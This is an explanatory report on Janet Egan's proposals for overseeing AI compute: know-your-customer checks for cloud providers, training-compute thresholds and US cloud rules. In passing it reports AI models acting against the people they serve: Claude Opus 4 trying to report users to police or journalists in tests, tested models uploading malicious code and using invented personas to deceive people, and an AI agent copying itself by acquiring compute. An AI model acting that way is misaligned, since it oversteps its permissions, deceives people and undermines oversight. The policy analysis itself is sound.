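# Janet Egan's proposals for overseeing AI compute

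## Who Janet Egan is and why she wants frontier AI overseen

Janet Egan is an Australian policy researcher who studies what artificial intelligence means for national security, particularly how governments can use computing power to control it. She began in the Australian government as a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She worked there on 5G security, foreign investment and critical infrastructure, and became the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience, according to CNAS's profile *Janet Egan*. She then took a master's degree at the Harvard Kennedy School. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which she wrote at Harvard with Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing power should have to verify their customers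 and report high-risk ones. Egan later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by November 2025 she was senior fellow and deputy director of its technology and national security program. She still held both titles when the podcaster Joseph Walker interviewed her on August 24, 2026, for *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*. Her position since then is less certain, because the menu of resident experts on the web page for CNAS's recent report *Sovereign Agents* does not list her.

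### Compute, chips and the cloud

Compute is the computing power and infrastructure that developers need to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, by passing huge amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The 2023 proposal concerns training.

Engineers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much compute went into a model, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s works at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A cluster half that size reaches the same total in 60 days. A rule based on total FLOP therefore applies equally to both projects, but a rule based on FLOP/s may cover only the larger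 cluster.

According to figures that Egan and Heim cite, the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Few developers can afford data centers on that scale, so most rent compute. They send code and data over a network to a provider, usually an American cloud company, and the chips stay in the provider's data center.

US export controls left a gap for chips rented through the cloud. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023. Sellers also need a license to export controlled goods to foreign organizations on BIS's Entity List. But a Chinese organization could still use the same chips through a cloud account, and in 2023 no US rule required the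 provider to check who the customer was.

Egan and Heim did not want Congress to close this gap with a complete ban, because they expected one to reduce US cloud companies' market share and push China toward its own chips or other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut the customer off, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

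### The risks in the 2023 paper

The paper first describes the danger from foreign militaries. The US government had introduced the chip controls because advanced AI could strengthen adversaries' armed forces and help governments abuse human rights. Remote access gave those forces, and dangerous non-state groups, a way around the controls.

Egan and Heim then widen the case to public safety. They borrow the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities. Such models might automate sophisticated cyberattacks, help non-experts design and obtain biological weapons, spread persuasive fake media, or cause harm by behaving in unexpected ways. Checking a customer's identity can expose a front company for a foreign military, but it does much less to prevent harm from a well-meaning laboratory's model. In that case the benefit is indirect: the government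 learns who is training the largest models and can ask them about safety. In a footnote, Egan and Heim describe a more direct use. An AI agent might spread like a computer worm and try to acquire compute to copy itself, which would be harder if providers required every customer to be a real legal entity.

In 2023 the evidence for most of this was expert forecasts. Egan and Heim relied on the rule of thumb that more training compute typically yields a more capable model, and on the difficulty of predicting which dangerous abilities such a model would have. These are reasons to watch the largest training runs, but they do not show that any particular run is dangerous.

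### The nuclear comparison

In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in the online journal Just Security in March 2025, Egan explained why she thinks government should act. President Trump had just ordered an AI Action Plan, and news reports said the government planned to fire 500 employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. Egan wanted to show an administration wary of regulation that such cuts would damage AI progress as well as safety.

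Egan starts from the history of nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported its expansion in the early 1970s, but by 1984, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds were against it. Egan cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. She adds that after the deadlier Chernobyl disaster of 1986, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

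She then argues that AI could cause a similarly notorious accident. AI-written code may contain hidden flaws that hackers can exploit, and future models may give many more people the knowledge to make biological weapons. Companies will probably not manage such risks on their own. Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so a disaster would lead them to support restrictive laws. US development would then stall, and China could pull ahead. Egan concludes that the government should keep its technical experts, test the most advanced models with their developers, track AI incidents in a central reporting system, and decide in advance who does what in a crisis.

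History supports Egan's claim that an accident can turn the public against a technology, but it lends much less support to her remedy. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), which she later wrote with Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers, acknowledges that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the reactor's containment worked as designed. The United States also had a dedicated nuclear regulator at the time of the accident. The backlash came even though safety engineering and oversight were in place and the public came to little harm. The paper also notes that US standards would never have allowed a reactor of Chernobyl's design, yet on Egan's figures that disaster depressed construction far beyond the Soviet Union. If AI follows the same pattern, a careless foreign developer could ruin the reputation of American AI however well Washington prepares.

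The percentages show an association, which doesn't establish how much of the decline the accident caused. US utilities were already canceling reactor orders before 1979 as construction costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. A nuclear program is also much easier to stop than software already running in countless products, because reactors are few and each needs a permit. The comparison still supports a smaller, reasonable argument that frightened legislators write bad rules and that officials who already understand the technology have a better chance of writing good ones.

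Egan had seen a government caught unprepared. In 2021, she told Walker, China restricted exports of urea, and Australia began to run short of the diesel exhaust fluid that much of its truck fleet needed. Her office had built models from trade data to find this kind of dependence, but the data did not separate the high-grade urea in the fluid from the low-grade urea in fertilizer. Officials learned of the problem when companies called them. They priced the world's largest charter aircraft, sought supplies from Indonesia and kept open a fertilizer factory that was about to close, and they solved the problem within months. The story supports her case for close contact with industry. It also shows that officials could improvise a solution when they had weeks to respond.

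### *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*

In the November 2025 report, Egan and her two co-authors propose a program for the US government to address the concern about backlash. They identify three main dangers from advanced AI: more autonomous cyber weapons, wider access to the know-how for biological weapons, and malfunctions that cause massive damage. For emergency planning, they instead divide incidents into attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that spread harm through critical infrastructure.

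Their evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. On biology, they cite the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory problems. GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 percent of experts in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to surpass a top team until after 2030. They also describe how Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. The test results show a knowledge barrier weakening and the toxin work shows a safeguard weakening, but neither shows a novice making a weapon. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because it includes real misuse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with few technical skills were using AI models for sophisticated attacks.

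Egan and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 as an example of unexpected behavior. When prompts encouraged the model to take initiative, it often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or to journalists. Other companies' models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic drew the criticism because it had published its results. Egan and colleagues see a bad incentive here, since a company that looks for problems and discloses them can appear more dangerous than a competitor that stays silent. They add that lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risk, because this might expose it to liability and regulation.

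This is why they call AI risk "a public problem in private hands." Companies understand the models, while government has the classified knowledge of weapons and the duty to protect the public. The report's nine recommendations are meant to bring the two together:

- To see risks early, the government should make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, its lead agency on AI risk and fund it at $59.2 million a year. CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal 2025. Congress should protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and officials should prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.
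- To change policy quickly, the White House should set up an interagency group on AI and national security. The group would write playbooks for different risk scenarios and report regularly to Congress, and the government would coordinate its approach with allies.
- To handle incidents, agencies should plan and rehearse with AI companies, review each serious incident afterward, and discuss good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

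The authors present oversight as a way to keep the United States ahead. Customers will not adopt technology they distrust, and in a 2024 Pew survey twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. If Washington sets no rules, companies will face different rules in different states, and other governments will shape global standards. Trust also matters abroad, because foreign buyers cannot inspect closed American models and must rely on the companies and US oversight.

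Egan and colleagues take seriously the objection that precaution slows American companies while Chinese ones press on, and they offer evidence for it. European organizations produced just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2 percent in 2024, a decline they connect with heavy regulation, though they grant that regulation is one cause among several. The EU's AI Act can explain little of that drop because it came into force only in August 2024. They also write that the United States would have given up transformative breakthroughs if leaders had followed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

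They reply that well-aimed safety rules can help an industry grow, citing aviation as the example. Early airline leaders asked for federal regulation because it would reassure passengers. In 1978 Congress abolished the board that controlled fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety mandate in place, and air travel became cheaper and more widely available. The authors concede that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI does.

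The reply holds for most of the program even without the aviation example. Funding CAISI or rehearsing a crisis makes work for officials, and it is hard to see how either would delay a product. Compulsory testing, however, would surely delay some releases. Under the plan the authors want officials to prepare, a developer could not release a model with dangerous dual-use abilities until it had shown adequate safeguards. The authors would use this power only once evidence showed that voluntary measures were failing, but they never say how much evidence is enough. By their own account, cooperation was already uneven in 2025, so a stricter reader could decide that it was time to use the power.

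### The incidents of 2026 and Egan's later views

By the summer of 2026 there were real cases as well as forecasts. AI models hacked a real company during a test, in what *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Mehta, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, finds deep flaws in the laboratories' security and in how government oversees them. Egan described a second case to Walker. The UK's AI Security Institute had misconfigured internet access while testing some of Anthropic's models. The models uploaded malicious code and used invented human personas to persuade people to add it to software libraries.

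Both cases fit Egan and Heim's 2023 warning about unexpected behavior. They also strengthen the argument for incident reporting, since the failures happened inside tests that outsiders would not normally see. The British case is uncomfortable for Egan because the mistake occurred at a government testing body, the kind of institution she wants Washington to build up. Expert evaluators therefore need containment too. The damage was limited, as Egan said, so her prediction of a public backlash remains untested.

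The US government did intervene bluntly, however. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Egan and her co-authors had asked for playbooks so that officials would have measured options ready, and Rasser's call for something between inaction and a shutdown suggests that officials did not have them. The episode also supports the skeptic's case, because it shows that a government able to act quickly on AI can also be heavy-handed.

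Egan's statements from August 2026 are more urgent than her writing of the year before. She expects attackers to have the advantage in cybersecurity for perhaps one to two years, until AI has repaired enough of the world's insecure code. She worries more about biology, because a single release can do enormous damage, and she wants governments to act before the danger is visible. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this harder because users can easily remove the safeguards. Yet she told Walker, "I don't think there's one clear right answer here," and she does not call for every model to stay closed, since that would concentrate power in a few companies in a couple of countries.

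She is also concerned about models that companies have not released, which she considers the most capable and least safeguarded. She would like Australia to ask companies that train models there to report on their unreleased ones. She is worried partly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems until people can no longer follow or control the process. She said some people close to the work expect it in 2027.

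In July 2026 she attended a meeting at the Vatican whose closing declaration urged countries and organizations not to enter that stage without the means to monitor, understand and halt it. Rivals who distrust each other would need a way to check that everyone was keeping such a promise, and Egan considers compute one of the more promising things to monitor. Data centers are physical facilities that others can find, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and email them around the world.

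## How the know-your-customer scheme would work

Egan and Heim's scheme is modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a firm to identify and verify its customers before serving them. It would place a similar duty on compute providers, because knowing how much compute a data center supplies is of little use to a government that does not know who is using it.

### Lessons from banking

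US banks must identify each customer and any beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company or own a large share of it. Banks also assess each customer's risk, investigate riskier customers more thoroughly, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people with something to hide split larger sums across several days or accounts, a tactic known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to try the same thing with compute and want regulators to show early that they will impose serious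 penalties.

Banking also shows how expensive such rules can become. They cite an estimate that compliance with financial crime rules cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022 and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. They expect their own scheme to cost far less, because only a few customers of a few large providers would use enough compute to fall under it. Those customers could also afford the paperwork, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. The argument is sound as long as few customers cross the threshold.

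### From the threshold to a report

The threshold is a total number of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train leading 2023 models such as GPT-4, which would cover only a handful of models. Government and industry would then review the number regularly. They might need to lower it as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or could raise it if defenses against misuse improve.

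In most cases the provider would know in advance that a customer was going to cross the threshold. Advanced chips were scarce in 2023, and a customer who wanted thousands of them usually had to negotiate with a sales team. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so the provider can finish its checks in time. A customer who reached the threshold before passing the checks would lose access.

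The checks resemble those at a bank. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It also gives the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number of each beneficial owner, which here means anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider verifies these details against government registries. It asks in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it. Afterward it watches for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer who said it would run a finished model.

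The provider must then decide whether the customer fits a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or the Entity List
- owners, directors or large data flows that link the customer to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the leading models of the day.

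After a match is reported, the government decides what to do and could order the provider to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to require a license before a provider could sell above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. They did not extend that requirement to Chinese companies outside the list, because they wanted the government to learn how those companies used American compute before restricting them.

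A new unit in the Commerce Department would design and enforce the scheme with help from BIS, FinCEN and outside researchers. Egan and Heim worry that the unit would know less about the technology than the companies it regulated, and could end up serving those companies' interests. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers, as in banking, and perhaps government investigations and spot checks.

The unit would also need foreign partners, since customers who dislike the checks could move to a provider in another country. European countries host about a quarter of the world's data centers. Egan and Heim propose starting with diplomacy and threatening to withhold American chips only if needed. In the longer term, they want an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them.

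### An illustration with 10,000 chips

Suppose the government sets the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but labels the estimate low-precision. A customer rents 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, about that of Nvidia's H100. At full speed, the chips together perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold in two million seconds, or about 23 days.

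Language model training typically runs chips at between 20 and 60 percent of their theoretical peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim. The provider bills by the chip-hour and does not see this percentage, so it can only multiply chip-hours by peak speed to get the most work the chips could have done. The table compares that maximum with the actual work if the chips run at 40 percent of their peak.

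| Day (rounded) | Chip-hours billed | Provider's figure (FLOP) | Share of threshold | Actual work at 40% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% (first warning) | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 19 | 4.4 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 80% (second warning) | 0.64 × 10²⁵ |
| 23 | 5.6 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 58 | 13.9 million | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 250% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

The checks therefore come early, which is safer than coming late. Chip-hours also include failed experiments and other work that never enters the final model. Egan and Heim note that the total compute used during development could be two to four times that of the training run. Some customers would go through the checks even though none of their models came near the threshold.

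The provider's figure is an upper bound only if it assumes a high enough peak speed. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, but chips such as the H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A customer who trained in the 8-bit format at 60 percent of its peak speed would get 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from each chip, more than the provider had counted. A rule could prevent this by requiring providers to use the peak speed of the fastest number format suitable for training.

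### Splitting the work among providers

If the same customer splits the job equally among four providers, each sees 25 percent of the threshold, and nobody receives even the first warning. Splitting it among three, at 33 percent each, would also avoid the warning.

A single provider can catch a customer who spreads a job over several of its data centers, because it has all the records. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that splitting a run among separate companies is much harder to detect but also hard to carry out. They estimate that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and that few companies have enough chips to take part. That estimate would be consistent with a rule that providers examine any job above a tenth of the threshold. The 2023 version of the scheme, in which warnings begin at 50 percent, would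 be easier to evade because a developer would need fewer providers.

The remedy in both papers is for providers to share information, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They ask for similar guidance on compute, or protection in a statute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. This would identify a customer who used the same name at every provider, but if the customer used a different shell company at each one, the lists would match only if they included the true owners.

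Technical progress has since made splitting easier. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model each learn from part of the data and constantly exchange updates, which requires very fast connections between chips. Newer methods let the copies work alone for longer, often cutting the exchanges by a factor of up to 500. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with its copies synchronized only every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the interval further to hide the pattern of exchanges. They conclude that structuring has become "significantly more feasible than before" and that work on KYC schemes is too slow to keep up. They were unsure how likely anyone was to attempt it at the frontier, because models trained this way had reached only about 10 billion parameters and performed worse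 than others of similar size.

Seferis and Fist (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They find that regulators could probably detect the known ways of splitting a training run, although their analysis does not hold if future methods allow training with almost no communication between sites. They also assume that providers verify customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The two papers are compatible, because detection may well be feasible once someone builds the reporting system, and Egan's complaint was that nobody was building it fast enough.

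### Hidden owners and unverifiable purposes

Shell companies were a known weakness of the banking rules. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new FinCEN requirement would reduce the problem. From January 2024, companies registered in the United States would have to tell the government who owned and controlled them.

Most of that support is gone. A Treasury rule exempted US companies in March 2025, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent. FinCEN will also delete the information it has collected about US persons. The final rule took effect on August 14, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must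 still report their foreign owners, but a foreign military could avoid this requirement by incorporating its front company in the United States.

A compute provider could still refuse to serve companies that don't name their owners. Egan and Heim expected companies to have this information ready because their banks ask for it. But the provider needs independent records to catch a company that lies. Without the federal reports, the scheme would rely more on Egan and Heim's fallback, in which a government team investigates customers itself. This is practical for a few dozen companies but much less so for thousands.

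A customer's purpose is even harder to verify. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim did not want to weaken these protections, because customers with valuable models would object or leave. They suggested that providers infer the purpose from information they already have, such as the number of chip-hours and how the customer wants the chips connected. They admitted that this needed more research, because both training and running a model can take huge amounts of compute.

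Some of that research now exists. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that repeated training steps leave in a facility's electricity use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that an operator had declared as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. This hid up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

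This supports the 2023 claim that a provider can learn something about a customer's purpose without reading code or data. A provider could use a power meter to detect that a customer had lied about training. But the meter cannot distinguish a weapons model from a translation model, so the provider would still have to ask what the training was for.

### Compute outside the scheme

A know-your-customer scheme limited to cloud companies would miss developers that own their data centers, because they have no cloud provider to check them. It would have missed the largest known training run of its time, which produced Grok-3. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and it was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The previous year, xAI had put 100,000 H100 chips into its own cluster in Memphis.

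Egan and Heim foresaw this gap and allowed for a broader definition of "compute provider" that would include companies using their own chips. They thought the president would probably have to grant new authority for it. Such a company wouldn't need to verify its own identity, but it would have to keep records and report large training runs, so the government would still learn who was working at the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest a database of large clusters and their owners, which could help regulators notice a company that failed to report.

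The 2023 proposal also leaves out compute for running finished models, though Egan and Heim called overseeing it a possible future policy tool. This omission matters more now because many models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that extra compute at this stage could make a model below a training compute threshold as capable as those above it. The main limit at the time was that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point.

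A provider could apply the same checks to customers who rent chips to run their own models, since it bills them for chip-hours too. The checks would be much less useful for overseeing someone who sends questions to another company's model, because the compute provider's records list that company as the customer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) thinks the same intermediaries could apply KYC to running models, but notes that they would face huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude further on users' privacy.

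### Whether training compute still identifies dangerous models

Egan and Heim acknowledged that small, specialized models, which their threshold would not cover, already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They left those models to other safeguards. The harder problem is that a FLOP count may no longer identify the most capable general-purpose models.

Training compute indicates a model's capability less reliably than it did in 2023. Erben and colleagues find that the link between capability and compute in pre-training, the long first phase of training, has weakened. Developers now gain more from later training stages, from data generated by other models and from longer reasoning when a model is used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Ansari still considers training compute thresholds useful as a first screen, but not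 sufficient by themselves. Erben and colleagues agree that training compute remains the best measure available before a model is released, because regulators can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 of which had numerical estimates above the illustration's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Hardware has advanced even faster. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month, while the original run took 90 to 100 days.

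Erben and colleagues would raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This threshold suits a government that wants to know who is working at the frontier, but it would work poorly for export control because a laboratory working for a foreign military could use almost five times GPT-4's training compute before anyone had to check its identity.

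That gets worse as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that it drops by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 10²⁴. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how, once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, more actors have reason to acquire it as the price falls. A regulator would therefore have to lower the threshold over time to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading, but raise it to follow the frontier.

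Regular reviews of the threshold, which Egan and Heim promise, would not resolve this conflict, because the threshold cannot be raised and lowered at the same time. Their suggestion of light identity checks for all cloud customers, with full due diligence only above the threshold, is a better answer. The threshold could then rise with the computing needs of frontier models, while providers used the identity checks to look for front companies. But providers would have to check far more customers, and the scheme would lose much of the cost advantage that Egan and Heim claimed it had over customer checks in banking.

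## How US cloud rules compare with her proposal

Making cloud companies identify their customers was already US policy when Egan and Heim published their paper. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Donald Trump (2021) ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. He was concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched their operations and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get the records. The order therefore covered foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service," in which customers rent servers and run their own software on them. It did not mention AI. It set no minimum amount of compute, so even free trial accounts were covered.

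Under the planned rule, providers would record each foreign customer's name, address, national identification number and means of payment, along with the IP address and time of every login. The Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts linked to a pattern of abuse. The order gave the department 180 days to propose the rule, but it took three years.

President Biden added AI to the cloud rules in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023, the same month that Egan and Heim's paper appeared. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Until the Commerce Department defined such models, that meant any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented the order as a further step in the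 national emergency over hacking and cited Trump's order as an earlier step. Given the dates and this legal history, there is little reason to credit Egan and Heim with the order's cloud provisions.

### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two presidents' instructions. According to *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, US cloud companies would have to run a customer identification program for foreign customers and report transactions that could result in someone training a large, potentially dangerous model. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later. Companies would also have to monitor the foreign firms that resell their services. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce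 Introduces New Obligations* explains that a provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller it knew had failed to fix its problems.

BIS's proposal resembles Egan and Heim's scheme in places. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance Scrutiny on Foreign Access to US Infrastructure* quotes the proposal's definition of a beneficial owner, which uses the same test of substantial control or 25 percent ownership. But US banking rules already used that test, so BIS did not necessarily take it from Egan and Heim.

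The main difference is who would be checked. Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on the few customers above a high compute threshold, whatever their nationality. BIS proposed identity checks on every foreign customer and none on Americans. That would cost providers more, and the government would learn nothing about an American laboratory training a dangerous model. Front companies could also escape the checks, because Trump's order counts any company organized under US law as a US person. Requiring providers to verify beneficial owners would have helped expose a foreign military behind an American company, at least where the customer told the truth.

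Commerce had not finalized the rule before Biden left office. In December 2024, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, 2024) still described it as proposed. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which withdrew the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have finished the identity checks. It had not done so by June 2026, when a visiting fellow at CNAS wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that cloud companies had no binding obligation to verify their customers.

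### What Heim and Egan told BIS

In December 2023, Heim and Egan responded to a BIS request for comments on Chinese companies' use of controlled chips through the cloud. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) built on their paper's argument that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. An exporter knows a chip's first buyer and can choose the first country it goes to, but after that the government cannot control who uses the chip or for what. A cloud company that checks its customers can control access by country and by user for as long as it provides the service.

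They supported Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which was well above the GPT-4 level they had suggested in their paper and excluded every model that existed at the time. They also asked Commerce to look beyond hacking when it updated the definition, since a model could be dangerous in other ways.

BIS would monitor activity below the threshold by collecting figures from US cloud companies every six months on how much compute they sold to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese jobs might mean that developers were splitting up large training runs, or that Chinese companies were sending routine work to American data centers to free their own chips for training. BIS could not tell from regional totals which explanation was right, but it would know where to investigate. The reporting would take little extra work because providers already had the figures.

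As in their paper, Heim and Egan wanted to keep above-threshold compute from companies on the Entity List, but not from whole countries "at this stage." They argued that a wider ban would hurt American industry and technological leadership, and that existing models had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify it. They added that the United States would learn of new dangers first, because Biden's order required American developers to report their safety tests. If those tests showed a serious risk, the government could quickly cut off a whole country.

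The case for waiting has since weakened, although the commercial objection remains. The reporting requirement ended when Biden's order was revoked, and the evidence on biology and hacking that Egan cited in 2025 is much more worrying than anything available in 2023. Her comment is therefore poor evidence that she would oppose a country-wide restriction today.

### Four roles for compute providers

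*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Egan wrote with seven others in March 2024, assigns compute providers four roles and treats customer checks as one part of that work. Egan is listed third, and according to the paper, its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

As securers, cloud providers would protect customers' models from theft and defend large AI services from attacks that could shut down services depending on them. As record keepers, they would store basic information about who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check what developers told the government. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules.

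Suppose the law requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a laboratory reports nothing. Its provider's records show enough chip-hours for 3 × 10²⁶. The provider examines how the chips communicated and concludes that they were probably training one large model. It informs the government, which asks the laboratory for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, orders the provider to suspend the account. To do this, the provider needs only billing records and basic hardware data. It would need access to the laboratory's code and data to check which data the laboratory trained on or whether the laboratory had run a required safety test. The paper describes confidential computing as a possible future way for customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

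The paper defends using private companies to help regulators by comparing them to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it. The comparison works well for identity checks but is weaker for enforcement, because airlines rarely have a financial stake in a particular passenger. Cloud companies often have a stake in their largest AI customers. The paper mentions Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Some cloud companies also build frontier models. A provider with a stake in a customer has a reason to accept that customer's explanation too easily, so the government would need to audit the provider as well.

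Biden's order would have made cloud companies keep records and verify identities, but only for foreign customers. The paper recommended also covering domestic customers who used frontier amounts of compute, then strengthening verification and enforcement. The 2024 rule stalled, so the US has not put even the requirements for foreign customers in place.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Export law was a separate obstacle. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This position let Chinese customers rent chips they could not buy.

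The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic backers, and the Senate was still considering the bill in June 2026.

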